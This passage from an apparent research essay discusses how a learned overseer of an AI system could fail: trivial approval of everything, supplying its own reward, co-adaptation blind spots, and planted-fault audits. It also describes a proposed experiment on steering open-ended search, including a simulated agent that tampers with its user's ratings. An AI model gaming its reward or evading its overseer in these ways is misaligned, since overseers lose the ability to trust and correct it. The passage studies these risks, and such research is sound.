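Developers would also have to choose a training objective for an overseer that learns. If they rewarded it for agreeing with people, they would have to penalise missed harms much more heavily than false alarms. Otherwise, if only 1% of changes are harmful, an overseer could agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time by approving everything. Developers would also have only 20 human judgements a day to train it on, with about one example of harm every five days. If the overseer generated its own judgements to fill the gap, it would be supplying its own reward, with the problems that brings. Developers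 could add a second overseer to judge the first, but it would need checking too.

The regress has to end with something that no learned overseer judges, such as people, a fixed test or a measured result. This may not be a problem if the work gets easier at each level. A person may need an hour to find the fault in a long reward function, but only a minute to confirm an overseer's report that line 40 removes the breakage penalty. OMNI-EPIC relies on a similar assumption, that a model can judge a task more easily than it can invent a good one. Overseer reports work for faults that are obvious once pointed out. They would help much less with the persuasive but mistaken research that worries Byrnes, because a person might accept the overseer's wrong explanation as well.

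Training the overseer and the system together also risks co-adaptation, which can give them the same blind spots. If the overseer learns mainly from the system's current output, it may lose the ability to recognise older kinds of harm, which the system could then reintroduce. Developers could test for this by adding known harmful changes, old and new, and counting how many the overseer finds. They would have to keep these tests out of the overseer's training. As in audits, planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

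### Can anyone steer an open-ended search?

Approving a good meta-objective is of little use if it doesn't control what the search produces. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a steering experiment in 2020 that would directly test whether it does. A controller would receive an exact ideal objective and set the incentives for an open-ended search. After each search, the experimenters would score the resulting agents on the ideal objective, and training would adjust the controller to raise that score. In a simulated world of evolving creatures, for instance, the controller might decide which creatures breed to produce a particular kind of animal.

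A convincing version would test the controller on objectives it hadn't trained on. This would take a lot of compute, because every trial requires a complete search. For example, trying ten sets of incentives for each of 100 objectives would take 1,000 searches.

Ecoffet and colleagues didn't run the experiment, but they cited an earlier method, Evolved Policy Gradients, as initial work in this direction. DERL has since done something similar on a small scale by learning reward formulas that raise an exact validation score, but its inner loop trains a model on set tasks rather than running an open-ended search. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment.

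Failure would be more informative than success. If a well-trained controller couldn't steer a search towards an objective it knew exactly, people with only a rough idea of what they want would be unlikely to do better by choosing incentives themselves. Even after a success, people would still have to write down the ideal objective.

The same set-up could test a small version of Byrnes's snake pit. Experimenters could build a simulated world in which an agent can tamper with its user's ratings, and let the controller choose any weighting of 100 signals. If the controller found weightings under which capable agents did their work and left the ratings alone, Byrnes's claim would be false at least for that world. If it found none, that would support the claim, though the controller might not have searched well enough.
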